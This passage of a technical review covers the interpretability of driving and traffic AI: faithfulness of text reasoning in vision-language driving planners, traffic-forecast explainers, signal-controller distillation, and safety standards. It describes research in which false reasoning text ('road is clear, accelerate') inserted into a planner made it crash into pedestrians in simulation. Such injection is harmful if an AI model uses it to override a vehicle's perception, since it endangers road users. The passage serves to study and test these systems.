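Nguyen and colleagues at Uber ran similar tests on three models in the CARLA simulator and found that ORION's text affected its trajectory, but not through its meaning. ORION had looked like the most faithful of the three when judged by agreement alone, with its text and actions matching in 74–100% of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds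 by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres.

Alpamayo 1.5 had much lower agreement in some situations. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of this to timing, since the car brakes early and the text still calls for slowing down after it has nearly stopped. When they replaced the model's text on an empty road, the planned trajectory changed in the direction the new text implied. Reasoning about a nonexistent car shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. In a closed-loop drive, the reasoning about a nonexistent car made the vehicle travel 20 metres less over about six seconds. As a control, they inserted the model's own text in the same way, which left the planned trajectory unchanged.

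Nguyen and colleagues call the causal link between text and driving in Alpamayo 1.5 strong, while Manalu and colleagues call the coupling in such models weak. Their measurements are closer, since both find that the text's meaning matters in Alpamayo 1.5, matters less in Alpamayo-R1 and barely matters in ORION. Manalu and colleagues compare the effects with that of blanking every camera, a change so drastic that an effect a fifth as large can still be considerable. A changed decision moved the end of the path by about two metres. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo in a simulator unlike its training data, which probably made its vision less reliable and the text more influential, so they describe their effect sizes as upper bounds.

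Manalu and colleagues state that Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 differ only in the final reinforcement learning stage. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, and either could have contributed to its improvement over R1. Both groups lean towards crediting reinforcement learning for the improvement.

### Changing the scene under a fixed text

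Engineers can also keep the reasoning text constant and change the road. Nguyen and colleagues inserted "road is clear, accelerate" into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning throughout a simulated drive and put an obstacle in the street. When the model wrote its own reasoning, it stopped every time.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the road | 3 of 4 |
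| Stopped car in the lane | 0 of 4 |

The text could override the camera images when the obstacle was small, but had no effect when the obstacle filled the lane. Four runs per obstacle are too few to show precisely at what size the text stops having an effect, and that size might differ on real roads. Still, the difference between the pedestrian and the car is too large to dismiss.

These crashes also show that when reasoning is faithful, so that the text controls the car, a mistake in the text can cause an accident. On another empty route, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four attempts, but it finished the route every time when given the instruction to accelerate. ORION's text has less effect on its driving, which limits the harm from its mistakes. When it mentioned a nearby red light, it got the colour right only 54% of the time.

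Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model's reasoning had named, such as a stopped truck, from every camera in which it appeared, then had the model write new text. Across 425 combinations of model and object, the new text never cited the missing object as if it were still there. This is good evidence that the text depends on the image. The trajectory didn't always change with the text, though. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

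They also compared the stated direction with the planned path in unedited scenes. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155. The measure may understate Alpamayo's agreement, because its text often describes small nudges around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its original line, and because the endpoint on a curved road depends mostly on the curve. AutoVLA's result is easier to interpret. Its path usually agrees with the stated direction, even though the path depends little on the content of the text.

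Blank images, by contrast, moved every model's path by more than two metres, so all four relied on their cameras to some extent. Other models that reason in text may not. In a study described by Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without reasoning, images and written background information. The models still planned well without the reasoning or the images, but planned worse without the written information. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of planning.

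Erasing a named object tests only causes that the text mentions, so it would miss a planner that was merely continuing to slow down.

### Training for consistent reasoning

Foutter and colleagues first checked whether better driving comes with better reasoning. A human annotator compared the reasoning text from two Alpamayo models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, on 200 samples. Steering accuracy improved most reliably where the later model's text was better, but it also improved in cases where neither text matched the scene and in some where the earlier text was better. The model had apparently learned to drive better by some means other than better reasoning.

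They then trained their own planner with a reward for consistency at every step. A second model, Pinocchio, checks whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification, and whether the trajectory fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. A text counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks.

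On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 27.7% of the planner's outputs were fully consistent before reinforcement learning. Rewarding only accurate trajectories raised this to 43.4%. Adding Pinocchio's reward raised it to 61.4% but also slightly increased the path error, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. The comparison somewhat favours Pinocchio because it was trained on labels from Google's Gemini, which also graded the results. On a sample of these judgements, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases.

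Foutter and colleagues hoped that consistent reasoning would help most in rare situations. They used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained planner identified the hazard in its text and responded accordingly in 7.6% of these scenes, which they describe as 1.6 times Alpamayo 1.5's rate. That is about five scenes against three, too few to establish a difference.

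The separate scores are more informative. The planner's path responded properly to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8%), but in only 5 of those did the text also give the hazard as the reason. The models had never trained on generated images, and Foutter and colleagues caution against treating the scores as a measure of driving ability.

### The case for language

The best argument for text explanations is that nobody has to list the concepts in advance. A language model can describe a fallen tree, the clear lane beside it and the dashed line that permits crossing, while a planner with a layer of named concepts can report the tree only if someone included that concept. NVIDIA's labels reflect this by leaving the set of causes open-ended, though the list of driving decisions is fixed. Developers can use these descriptions, like heat maps, as a source of hypotheses to test.

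Language can also improve driving without explaining it. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it leads to better decisions, whether or not it is faithful. Alpamayo-R1's lower error on difficult scenes is evidence of functional reasoning, whatever caused the improvement. SimLingo, another driving model trained with language, had leading closed-loop results on Bench2Drive, although NVIDIA classes it among models that mostly act without explicit reasoning.

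A company that wants only the driving benefit may not need text in the car. *Alpamayo-R1* notes in its survey of earlier work that VLM-AD uses a vision-language model to supervise training, and that DiMA transfers such a model's knowledge to a smaller planner that contains no language model. This kind of planner avoids the delay of writing text, but engineers have to explain its decisions by other means.

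## Traffic forecasting and signal control

Traffic forecasting and signal control models use inputs such as sensor speeds and queue lengths, which are easier to name than parts of a camera image. Attribution methods can therefore trace an output to "speed at sensor 41, ten minutes ago" instead of a patch of pixels. Interpretation is still difficult because readings across a city rise and fall together, and average results hide the rare situations that matter most.

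### How a reading travels through the sensor graph

METR-LA, a standard dataset, contains readings every five minutes from 207 road sensors in Los Angeles, according to *Embedding spatial context in urban traffic forecasting with contrastive pre-training* (2025). A graph neural network passes information along the roads that link the sensors. Developers can give each link a weight that falls with road distance and drop the weakest links, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains. In each round, the network updates every sensor from its neighbours:

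$$h_i' = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,W h_j\Big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the list of numbers stored for sensor $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from $j$ to $i$ (each sensor also has a link to itself), and $W$ is a learned matrix that all sensors share. ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Suppose that traffic on a motorway passes sensors A, B and C, which read 100, 90 and 30 km/h because of a jam at C. Suppose also that each round of updates replaces a sensor's value with 70% of that value plus 30% of the value at the next sensor ahead. After one round, B drops to 72 and A to 97, but A's change comes only from B's original reading. After a second round, A drops to 89.5, and part of that drop comes from the jam at C, because B's value now reflects it.

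The network also has to combine readings over time. The model in *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026) does this in blocks of three steps. A temporal convolution combines recent readings at each sensor, a graph convolution mixes information between sensors up to $K-1$ links apart, and a second temporal convolution combines the results over time. An engineer can use the graph convolution's limited range to check explanations of a forecast. With one block and $K = 3$, a sensor five links away can't have influenced the forecast, so an explanation that highlights it is wrong.

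*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* recommends directed links because traffic on a one-way road moves downstream. But a queue grows backwards from a blockage, and a graph with links only in the direction of travel could not pass a warning to the sensors behind it.

### Finding the sensors and intervals behind a forecast

A mask explainer gives each link or reading a number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers to minimise

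$$\big|f(G) - f(M \odot G)\big| + \lambda \sum_i M_i$$

where $f(G)$ is the forecast from the full graph and $f(M \odot G)$ is the forecast after the mask has scaled each input. The first term keeps the forecast close to the original, and the second pushes the mask towards zero. The inputs that keep high values are the explanation.

Shapley values give each input a share of the traffic forecast. An hour of METR-LA contains 2,484 readings, too many to compute exact Shapley values for each one, so engineers can group them by sensor or time interval. *TrafPS* (2024) uses Shapley values in a visual tool for interpreting traffic. A counterfactual explainer searches for the smallest change in the readings that would turn a forecast of a jam into one of free flow.

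Zero is a poor substitute for a missing speed reading because it means that traffic has stopped. The sensor's usual speed at that hour is safer, but the attribution scores then explain only why the forecast differs from a normal day's forecast.

### Correlated sensors and learned links

If two sensors stand 200 metres apart and always report nearly the same speed, a model can rely on either one or on their average and make the same forecasts. A mask explainer will tend to keep one sensor and drop the other, and may keep the other one instead if it starts from different random values. Shapley values depend on which weights the model happened to learn. Neither method shows which sensor matters more on the road. Reporting one score for the whole stretch is better. An engineer who needs to know which sensor the model depends on, perhaps because one is unreliable, can feed the model a false reading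 from each in turn.

Many newer models also learn the links between sensors. *General Semantic Knowledge Infusion for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting* (2026) describes a shift from fixed adjacency matrices, the tables of link weights $A_{ij}$, to matrices that change during training, and calls such a matrix "somewhat interpretable". According to *SUSTeR* (2025), Graph WaveNet, an early example, learns a list of numbers for each sensor and converts the similarity between two lists into a link weight.

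A strong link between two roads in a forecasting model does not show that traffic on one affects the other. Roads on opposite sides of a city may both slow down at eight in the morning because people are driving to work. The link helps the forecast, but closing one road would not delay traffic on the other, so a planner who used such links to choose diversion routes could make a serious mistake. Changing a reading and rerunning the model does not solve this, because it shows only what changes the forecast. To determine what changes the traffic itself, *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) first requires the causal structure of the network. Records of past road closures would be one source of evidence about that structure.

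### Testing the explanations

*GINTRIP* (2024) presents a forecasting model with a built-in explanation and measures the explanation's faithfulness on the traffic datasets PeMS04, PeMS07 and PeMS08. Like the sufficiency and necessity tests for camera images, it measures how much the forecast changes when the model receives only the selected part of the graph, or only the rest. If the full graph gives 40 km/h, the selected sensors alone give 42, and the remaining sensors give 75, the differences of 2 and 35 suggest a good explanation. But if one of the remaining sensors nearly duplicates a selected one, the remaining sensors might give 43, and the selected sensors would look unnecessary even though the model was using them.

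Comparable recent tests on traffic forecasts are hard to find, so the best new evidence about these explainers comes from other graphs. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (2026) tests explainers on Wikipedia data by measuring how far the model's predicted probabilities shift, where a smaller shift is better. With the explanation limited to 2% of the graph, the paper's own method, MemExplainer, scored 0.059, the next-best method scored 0.103, and GNNExplainer, a well-known mask method, scored 0.146. However, the standard deviations were about twice the averages, so the quality of explanations varied greatly between predictions. The averages are therefore little help to a traffic engineer, who usually wants to explain one particular forecast.

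*Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) compares counterfactual explainers by validity, the share of cases in which the altered graph changes the model's answer. On the Fingerprint dataset, the explainer CLEAR succeeded in 73% of cases and a random baseline, iRand, in 0.09%. On MSRC, CLEAR succeeded in 24% and iRand in 96%. High validity is therefore weak evidence that an explainer is good when almost any change alters the answer. For the same reason, tests of counterfactuals on traffic forecasts should include a random baseline.

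### What a signal controller learns

Unlike a forecast, which only informs decisions, a signal controller makes one every few seconds. In reinforcement learning, developers define the controller's task by a state, an action and a reward. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) uses a simulated four-way junction, where the state is a list of 21 numbers that covers the current lights and the traffic in eight incoming lanes. The action is the next phase, a set of movements that can safely have a green light together. The reward is the change in total waiting time, and is negative when waiting grows.

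Many controllers learn a value for each action in each state:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s, a\Big]$$

The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards $r_t$, and the controller picks the action with the highest value. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight future rewards get. A delay ten decisions ahead counts 11% as much as an immediate one when $\gamma$ is 0.8, and 35% as much when it is 0.9. In *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2019) had to raise $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.9 for heavy traffic, because clearing a long queue requires planning further ahead.

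An engineer should read the controller's reward function before looking at any explanation of the controller, because a reward that counts only total waiting time may be enough to explain long waits on a side street.

Researchers compare learned controllers with several older kinds. Fixed-time control repeats a set schedule, while actuated control extends or ends a green light based on the vehicles it detects. According to *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), SCATS and SCOOT, two widely used adaptive systems, choose from signal plans that engineers designed by hand. Max-pressure control favours movements with a long queue before the junction and a short one beyond it.

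Learned controllers usually outperform conventional ones in simulation. At one simulated junction, the controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reduced delay by 46.3% compared with fixed-time control and by 34.4% compared with actuated control. The second comparison is more relevant to cities that already have actuated signals. *SymLight* (Liao, Mei and Zhang, 2025) cites a 2021 estimate that fewer than 5% of North American junctions with signals use adaptive control of any kind, and names the opacity of neural controllers as one obstacle to adoption.

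### Shapley scores for a controller

Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, studied how to explain signal control at complicated junctions such as roundabouts with signals. They used Shapley values to measure how much each detector in the road contributed to the choice of signal phase. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes their test site as a four-way junction with a roundabout and an underpass. Detectors farther from the junction received higher scores, which *The Real Deal* (2022) attributes to their being better indicators of congestion.

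That explanation is sensible, since a queue that reaches a distant detector is already long. The city can also act on it, because a fault in a distant detector probably affects the controller more than a fault in a nearer one. *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan, 2021) similarly computed the effect of each input on each action, which matters because a long queue can make the controller more likely to choose one phase and less likely to choose another.

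Shapley values can't reveal a problem that is missing from the input. Gozlan and Goldman placed a stationary vehicle in a lane beyond the range of the sensors, so the controller's readings stayed normal while a queue grew undetected. Their method, SPOT, samples the controller's likely choices, simulates each one for three decisions (15 seconds), and compares the results. At one point during the blockage, SPOT recommended that the operator override the controller, while the Shapley scores showed no sign of the problem.

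In the demonstration, the recommendation came only ten seconds after the vehicle stopped, when little of a queue can have formed, so the blockage may not have caused it. Rerunning the simulation from the same moment without the blockage would settle this. The simulator also included the stationary vehicle, whereas a real control room's simulator would include it only if someone had reported it. Gozlan and Goldman have not yet tested SPOT with operators.

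### Controllers that an engineer can read

Ault and colleagues restricted the controller itself to a readable form. It computes a priority for each phase from quantities such as the number of stopped vehicles and their waiting time, then gives the green light to the phase with the highest priority. Each input can either only raise the priority or only lower it. An engineer can therefore check from the sign of a weight that a longer queue never lowers a phase's priority, which isn't possible with a neural network.

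In one simple example, cars have built up in the eastbound left-turn lane at a junction, but the light stays green for westbound traffic because westbound scores 22.53 and eastbound 19.31. The speed of the cars approaching in the westbound left-turn lane contributes 11.04 of the westbound score. Without it, the score would fall to 11.49 and the light would change. If the eastbound lane is too short for its queue, an engineer can raise the weight on that queue.

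Ault and colleagues tested the full version in a simulation of a busy junction in Murray, Utah, using traffic recorded on three days. It reduced delay by up to 19.4% compared with actuated control, though a neural controller did better. A slower search found weights that cut delay by up to 30% and roughly matched the neural controller, but it needed at least 600 simulated days of traffic to equal actuated control. The full version has 352 adjustable numbers. An engineer can check the direction of each one's effect, but there are too many for her to predict the next signal phase in her head.

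SymLight produces much shorter policies. It builds formulas one symbol at a time and tests them in simulation. For one Hangzhou dataset it found

$$\text{priority} = LI \times DI^2$$

where $LI$ measures how full the incoming lane is and $DI$ is the share of the junction's vehicles that are in that lane and close enough to get through on one green light. Each phase's priority is the sum over its movements. Average travel time with SymLight was 90 seconds, against 121 for max-pressure control and 120 for MPLight, a neural controller. The short formulas also transferred well. When Liao and colleagues moved controllers from a Hangzhou dataset to Atlanta without retraining, SymLight's average was 240 seconds and MPLight's was 328, while max-pressure control took 261.

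The Hangzhou formula is short enough that an engineer can find a weakness by reading it. It has no term for traffic in the lane beyond the junction, so it will still give cars a green light when that lane is too full for them to enter. SymLight's search could have used data from the outgoing lanes, but apparently including them did not improve the average enough on that dataset.

### A tree that is right 95% of the time

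Developers can also train a neural controller first and then fit a small decision tree to its choices, which researchers call distillation. VIPER is a common method, and *The Real Deal* reports its use on traffic signals. *MAVIPER* (2022) describes the steps:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action the neural network would choose.
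3. Resample the states so that those with more at stake appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree, repeat the process, and keep the best tree.

Running the tree itself matters because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached. The weight of a state in the resampling step is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the state if the network is in control. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action.

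Consider a four-way junction with two phases, north–south and east–west. The neural controller receives the queue lengths, the occupancy of the exits and a signal from approaching ambulances. A developer distils it into a tree of depth two that uses only the queues:

- If more than 8 cars are waiting north–south, give north–south the green light, unless more than 12 are waiting east–west.
- Otherwise, give east–west the green light if more than 3 cars are waiting there, and north–south if not.

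On 1,000 recorded states, the tree chooses the same phase as the network in 950. In 30 of the other 50, the two phases are almost equally good, and the wrong choice adds 5 vehicle-seconds of delay. In 15, the northern exit is full. The network holds the north–south traffic, but the tree lets it into the junction, where it blocks the other direction too and adds 600 vehicle-seconds of delay. In the last 5, an ambulance is approaching and the tree keeps it at a red light.

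Now compare a tree that first tests whether the exit is full and then makes a single, cruder test of the queues. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Tree | Agreement | Near-ties wrong | Full exits missed | Ambulances stopped | Extra delay, excluding ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queues only | 95% | 30 | 15 | 5 | 9,150 vehicle-seconds |
| Exit first, then queues | 93% | 65 | 0 | 5 | 325 vehicle-seconds |

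The tree with the lower agreement is far better. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which introduced VIPER, also gives an example in which the worse policy scores higher on unweighted agreement. VIPER's weights would correct this problem here because each full exit would count 120 times as much as a near-tie, but no weighting can help a tree that has no input for the exit.

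The weights also reflect only what the reward measures. If the reward counts an ambulance as one vehicle, holding it for 30 seconds reduces the reward about as much as holding a van, and VIPER will give the state a low weight. The developer has to penalize ambulance delays more heavily or handle ambulances with a separate rule. She should also construct rare states to test the tree on, because a thousand ordinary ones may contain no ambulance.

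A decision tree distilled from a neural signal controller may not explain the network, even if the tree performs well. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) distils a neural controller for an electricity grid and finds that the tree-based copy can rely on different inputs while performing as well or better. If a city uses the tree to control its traffic lights, the tree's rules are the actual reasons the lights change. If the city keeps the network and only shows the tree to operators, the tree is a post hoc explanation and could be wrong about why the network acted.

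### Language models at the junction

Some recent controllers use a language model that reads a description of the traffic, writes out its reasoning and chooses a signal phase. In *ProcessLight*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) require the model to work through fixed steps, including local demand, congestion beyond the junction and fairness between phases. They trained all the learned controllers on synthetic traffic and tested them in simulation on traffic data from Jinan and Hangzhou. AdvancedCoLight is a neural controller, and LLMLight is an earlier language-model controller.

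| Controller | Jinan 3: travel time | Jinan 3: queue | Hangzhou 1: travel time | Hangzhou 1: queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 463 s | 282 | 565 s | 170 |
| Max-pressure | 298 s | 95 | 344 s | 39 |
| AdvancedCoLight | 286 s | 78 | 329 s | 27 |
| LLMLight | 292 s | 85 | 337 s | 34 |
| ProcessLight | 284 s | 78 | 315 s | 30 |

Max-pressure control, which needs no learning, achieves most of the improvement over fixed-time control. ProcessLight leads the neural controller by under 1% in Jinan and about 4% in Hangzhou, though its queues there were longer. Training the neural controller on local traffic might remove that lead. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review published a month earlier, concludes that the evidence supports using language models for explanation and strategy suggestions but does not show that they control signals better than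 specialist methods.

The model's written reasoning is easier to check in signal control than in a car. The model has to state claims such as "the east–west queue is longer than the north–south queue", and software compares each claim with the sensor data. This matters for training because rewarding only the final choice can reinforce a false claim when the chosen phase happens to be right. When Zhao and colleagues inserted errors into the reasoning, training with such rewards would have pushed 22% of the reasoning steps in the wrong direction.

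A true claim in a model's reasoning may still have no effect on its decision. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues delete one step of the reasoning and record how much the probabilities of the signal phases change. The steps with the most effect generally described the factor that determined the best phase, such as congestion beyond the junction. This is encouraging, but deleting text can disturb a model regardless of the text's meaning, as the tests on driving models showed. Paraphrasing each step instead of deleting it would have been a useful control.

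Other designs limit the language model's direct control of the signals. In *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026), the model adjusts the settings of an ordinary controller after an incident. In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), a safety filter checks every recommendation before the signals change. *VLMLight* (2025) reserves its slower language reasoning for unusual situations such as an approaching ambulance, the kind of state that the small tree got wrong.

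### Crash risk and maintenance

Safety engineers use similar explanations for models that detect crashes or estimate where they are likely. *TrafPS* cites *Toward safer highways*, which applied Shapley values to real-time accident detection. In a detection model, a sudden drop in speed may well get a high importance score because crashes slow traffic, so preventing the drop would not prevent the crash.

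Explanations of a crash-risk model can mislead engineers about the effect of changing a road. Suppose a county puts warning signs on its most dangerous bends, and crashes fall from four a year to three at each of them, while other bends have one a year. A model trained on the current data will associate signs with three times as many crashes, and a Shapley explanation will correctly show that the sign raised the predicted risk. But if the county removed the signs, crashes would go back up to four a year. To measure the effect of a change, engineers need to compare crashes before and after it with those at similar untreated sites, or run an experiment.

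In infrastructure maintenance, an explanation helps an inspector decide where to look. A prediction that a rail fastener will fail is more useful if the model also indicates whether vibration, temperature or past wear was responsible. The inspector can then check the fastener. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* (2026) reviews this work and finds no standard measure of explanation quality and little testing under field conditions. It reports a sample of 163 studies, but its screening figures leave only 127.

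### Effects across a network

Engineers have more time to examine these models than a safety driver has to examine a car's decision. They can run a new signal policy in simulation for weeks, compare its choices with those of the existing controller, and introduce it at one junction first. Conventional limits also prevent the worst errors. In Ault and colleagues' design, for example, the controller can't give conflicting movements a green light at the same time, whatever priorities it computes.

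But one mistake can affect many more people. SymLight uses the same formula at every junction in a network, so if the formula lacked a term for full exits, every junction would have the same fault. The harm can also appear far from its cause, since a controller that clears its own queue quickly may fill the next junction. An explanation of the first junction's decision would show a sensible response to a long queue. To find the fault, engineers have to measure delay across the whole network, including side streets and junctions outside the area the controller manages.

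Forecasts can also change the traffic they predict. If a city publishes a forecast of a jam and enough drivers take another route, the jam may never form, and the forecast will appear wrong. Retraining on that day's data would lead the model to associate the same conditions with free-flowing traffic, unless the data also record that the city published the forecast.

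## Using interpretability in testing, monitoring and safety cases

A car maker puts the same planner into every car it sells, so it has to show beforehand that the planner is safe enough, whereas a city can try a new signal controller at one junction before installing it at a hundred. Interpretability can help engineers choose what to test and monitor cars on the road. It can also supply evidence for the written argument that a safety assessor reads, though it has achieved the least in this use so far.

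### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a sensor that fails or a program that crashes. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that it was not developed for software that learns from data. It offers little guidance for cases where nothing in the car has broken, such as when a planner runs exactly as built and still drives the car through a red light.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard's process as a loop. Engineers write the requirements, work out what harm could follow if the system doesn't meet them, and look for triggering conditions, the circumstances in a scene that cause hazardous behaviour in a system without a fault. If the system responds badly to one of these conditions, the engineers modify it and repeat the process. Otherwise, they test it on known hazardous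 scenarios, then search for unknown ones. The standard requires acceptance criteria for each hazard, but Kuznietsov and colleagues found that it doesn't specify these for AI functions, and that specific guidance on designing such functions was missing.

ISO filled part of this gap in December 2024 with the specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover its shortcomings. According to the specification, the technology is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee a low risk. The document therefore focuses on how a company should build an assurance argument for its own project and re-evaluate it periodically while the cars are in use.

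Explanation methods also come closest to official recognition in ISO/PAS 8800. In a draft from August 2024, ISO listed "Attention or saliency maps", "Interpretable latent features" and "Verifying feature selection" among the measures developers can take during training. The list was in an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. The published edition has an informative annex with the same title.

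The AMLAS method, from the University of York, is more specific about machine learning. Its six stages cover scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and produce 34 pieces of evidence. Developers must use data that has never influenced the training for the final verification. They must also keep a log in which they predict and document the model's errors. According to Borg and colleagues, the method's two main ways of verifying a model are testing and formal verification. An explanation of the model could still be included in the error log if developers can use it to predict where the model will go wrong.

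### Why assessors want an argument

Under older safety standards for machinery, an engineer rates the risk of a function to get a safety integrity level, then looks up the measures for that level in a table. The German research project ExamAI examined whether these tables could be extended to AI. Adler and Klaes (2022) argue in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that such tables could hardly work for AI.

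One of their reasons is the gap between required and achieved failure rates. At the highest integrity level, a safety function should fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Learned models for common classification tasks were wrong between once in 10 and once in 1,000 times, even after developers had applied many of the usual precautions. The figures are from 2022, and a car can still brake after misreading one camera frame. The standards also apply their numerical targets only to random hardware failures, so nobody had ever stated how effective the listed software measures were, which makes it hard to say what an equally effective measure for AI would be.

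Adler and Klaes propose assurance cases instead. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence and explicit assumptions. Suppliers can write a case for each component, and the manufacturer connects the cases. The supplier of a planner might claim that the planner stops at red lights, provided that the perception system reports the light's colour correctly. The perception supplier then has to support that assumption in its own case.

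In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence in safety cases into seven families, one of which they call mechanistic. A measured link between an internal feature and a planner's output would presumably belong in that family. Their scheme covers AI in general, and its worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so a car maker could use it to classify such evidence but not to determine how strong the evidence is.

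### Five roles and the SafeX framework

Kuznietsov and colleagues sorted the publications in their review by what the explanations do for safety, and found five roles.

| Role | Example from the review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | A pedestrian detector that learns typical examples, which engineers can inspect | Needs expert knowledge and, often, labelled concepts |
| Surrogate model | A simpler model that predicts from the surroundings how well a camera detector will do | Gives no formal guarantee about the original |
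| Monitoring | A decision tree that checks a planner's lane changes | Adds computation, and may be too simple to recognise unsafe actions |
| Auxiliary explanation | A heat map or attention map beside the output | Can look plausible and be wrong |
| Validation | A readable algorithm that makes other road users behave dangerously in tests | Takes too long to run in a moving car |

The surrogate in the table fits ISO 21448 particularly well. Its developers computed Shapley values to find which environmental conditions most affect detection. A condition with a large negative effect is a candidate triggering condition, which engineers can then test. Validation is the smallest group, with five publications, although car makers arguably need the most help with testing.

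Kuznietsov and colleagues combine the roles in a framework called SafeX. A monitoring system between the car and its user receives explanations and warnings from the perception, planning and control modules, checks each module's output, and answers the user's questions. In one version, all three modules are opaque networks with heat maps, surrogates and monitors added. In the other, the modules themselves are interpretable. For example, the planner searches a small tree of manoeuvres such as "change lane left", and an engineer can follow the search.

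SafeX is a concept, and the review reports no car or simulation that runs it. Its safety benefit depends on the layers failing at different times. If a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and a monitor catches 90% of the misses, together they miss 1 in 10,000. But if half of the detector's misses happen in low sun, and the monitor uses the same camera and catches none of those, the pair misses at least 1 in 2,000. The review recommends independent layers, which in practice means using a different algorithm and also different sensors or training data.

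### From a "car ahead" feature to a test

Motzkus and Bernhard found a link between "car ahead" features and the traffic-light score in the planner GTRS. An engineer could use this explanation to identify situations that might mislead the planner. If the traffic-light score depends partly on the car in front, the planner could make a mistake at a red light with no car ahead, or when the car ahead drives through on red. These are only candidate triggering conditions, because the link alone doesn't show that the planner ever makes a wrong decision.

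The engineer begins with 300 red-light scenes from 300 different junctions. She uses a simulator to make several versions of each, including one with a car waiting at the line, one with an empty lane, and one in which the car ahead drives through the red light. She adds a version with a green light and an empty lane, because a planner that always stopped would otherwise pass every test. Each test begins with the vehicle 20 metres from the line, travelling at 30 km/h. It can stop in that distance by braking at 1.7 m/s², so lack of room would not explain a failure.

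She writes down the pass criterion before she runs anything. The planner must not cross the line on red in any version, and it must drive on in at least 98% of the green scenes. She also records the traffic-light score that the planner predicts for one fixed proposal that crosses the line. Suppose that score is 0.02 with a waiting car and 0.30 without one. The planner may still stop in both cases, but it is closer to going without the car, which a test of the final decision alone would not reveal.

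Suppose she gets the results in the middle column. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Version of the scene | Errors before the repair | Errors after it, in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Red, car waiting ahead | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Red, empty lane | 18 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Red, car ahead drives through | 41 of 300 | 2 of 300 |
| Green, empty lane | 3 of 300 | 5 of 300 |

The triggering conditions are now real. The top row, which looks like most recordings of red lights, would not have revealed them.

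Deleting the "car ahead" features would be a poor fix because they also help GTRS avoid hitting the car ahead. The developer could instead cut only their link to the traffic-light output, since GTRS computes that output separately. She could also retrain the planner on more examples of empty lanes and drivers running the light. Retraining is more likely to teach the planner to use the light itself, but it also changes the activations, so the old sparse autoencoder may no longer fit and the engineer may have to find the features again.

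The retest uses new junctions, because the developer has studied the old ones and may have fitted the repair to them. The planner now passes three of the four versions but still fails the criterion, because it twice followed another car through a red light. The engineer wrote the criterion down before testing because it would be tempting at this point to accept two errors in 300. The developer revises the planner again, and when it eventually passes, the engineer also repeats the ordinary tests to check that the repair hasn't damaged something else.

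In the safety case, the claim would be that the planner stops at red lights whatever the car ahead does, and the evidence would be the paired tests. The feature explains why the engineer chose those scenes. An assessor who distrusts sparse autoencoders could ignore the feature and still accept the test results.

### How many scenes are enough

Even a perfect result would prove less than it seems to. If a planner fails in a fraction $p$ of scenes, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent scenes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

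$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

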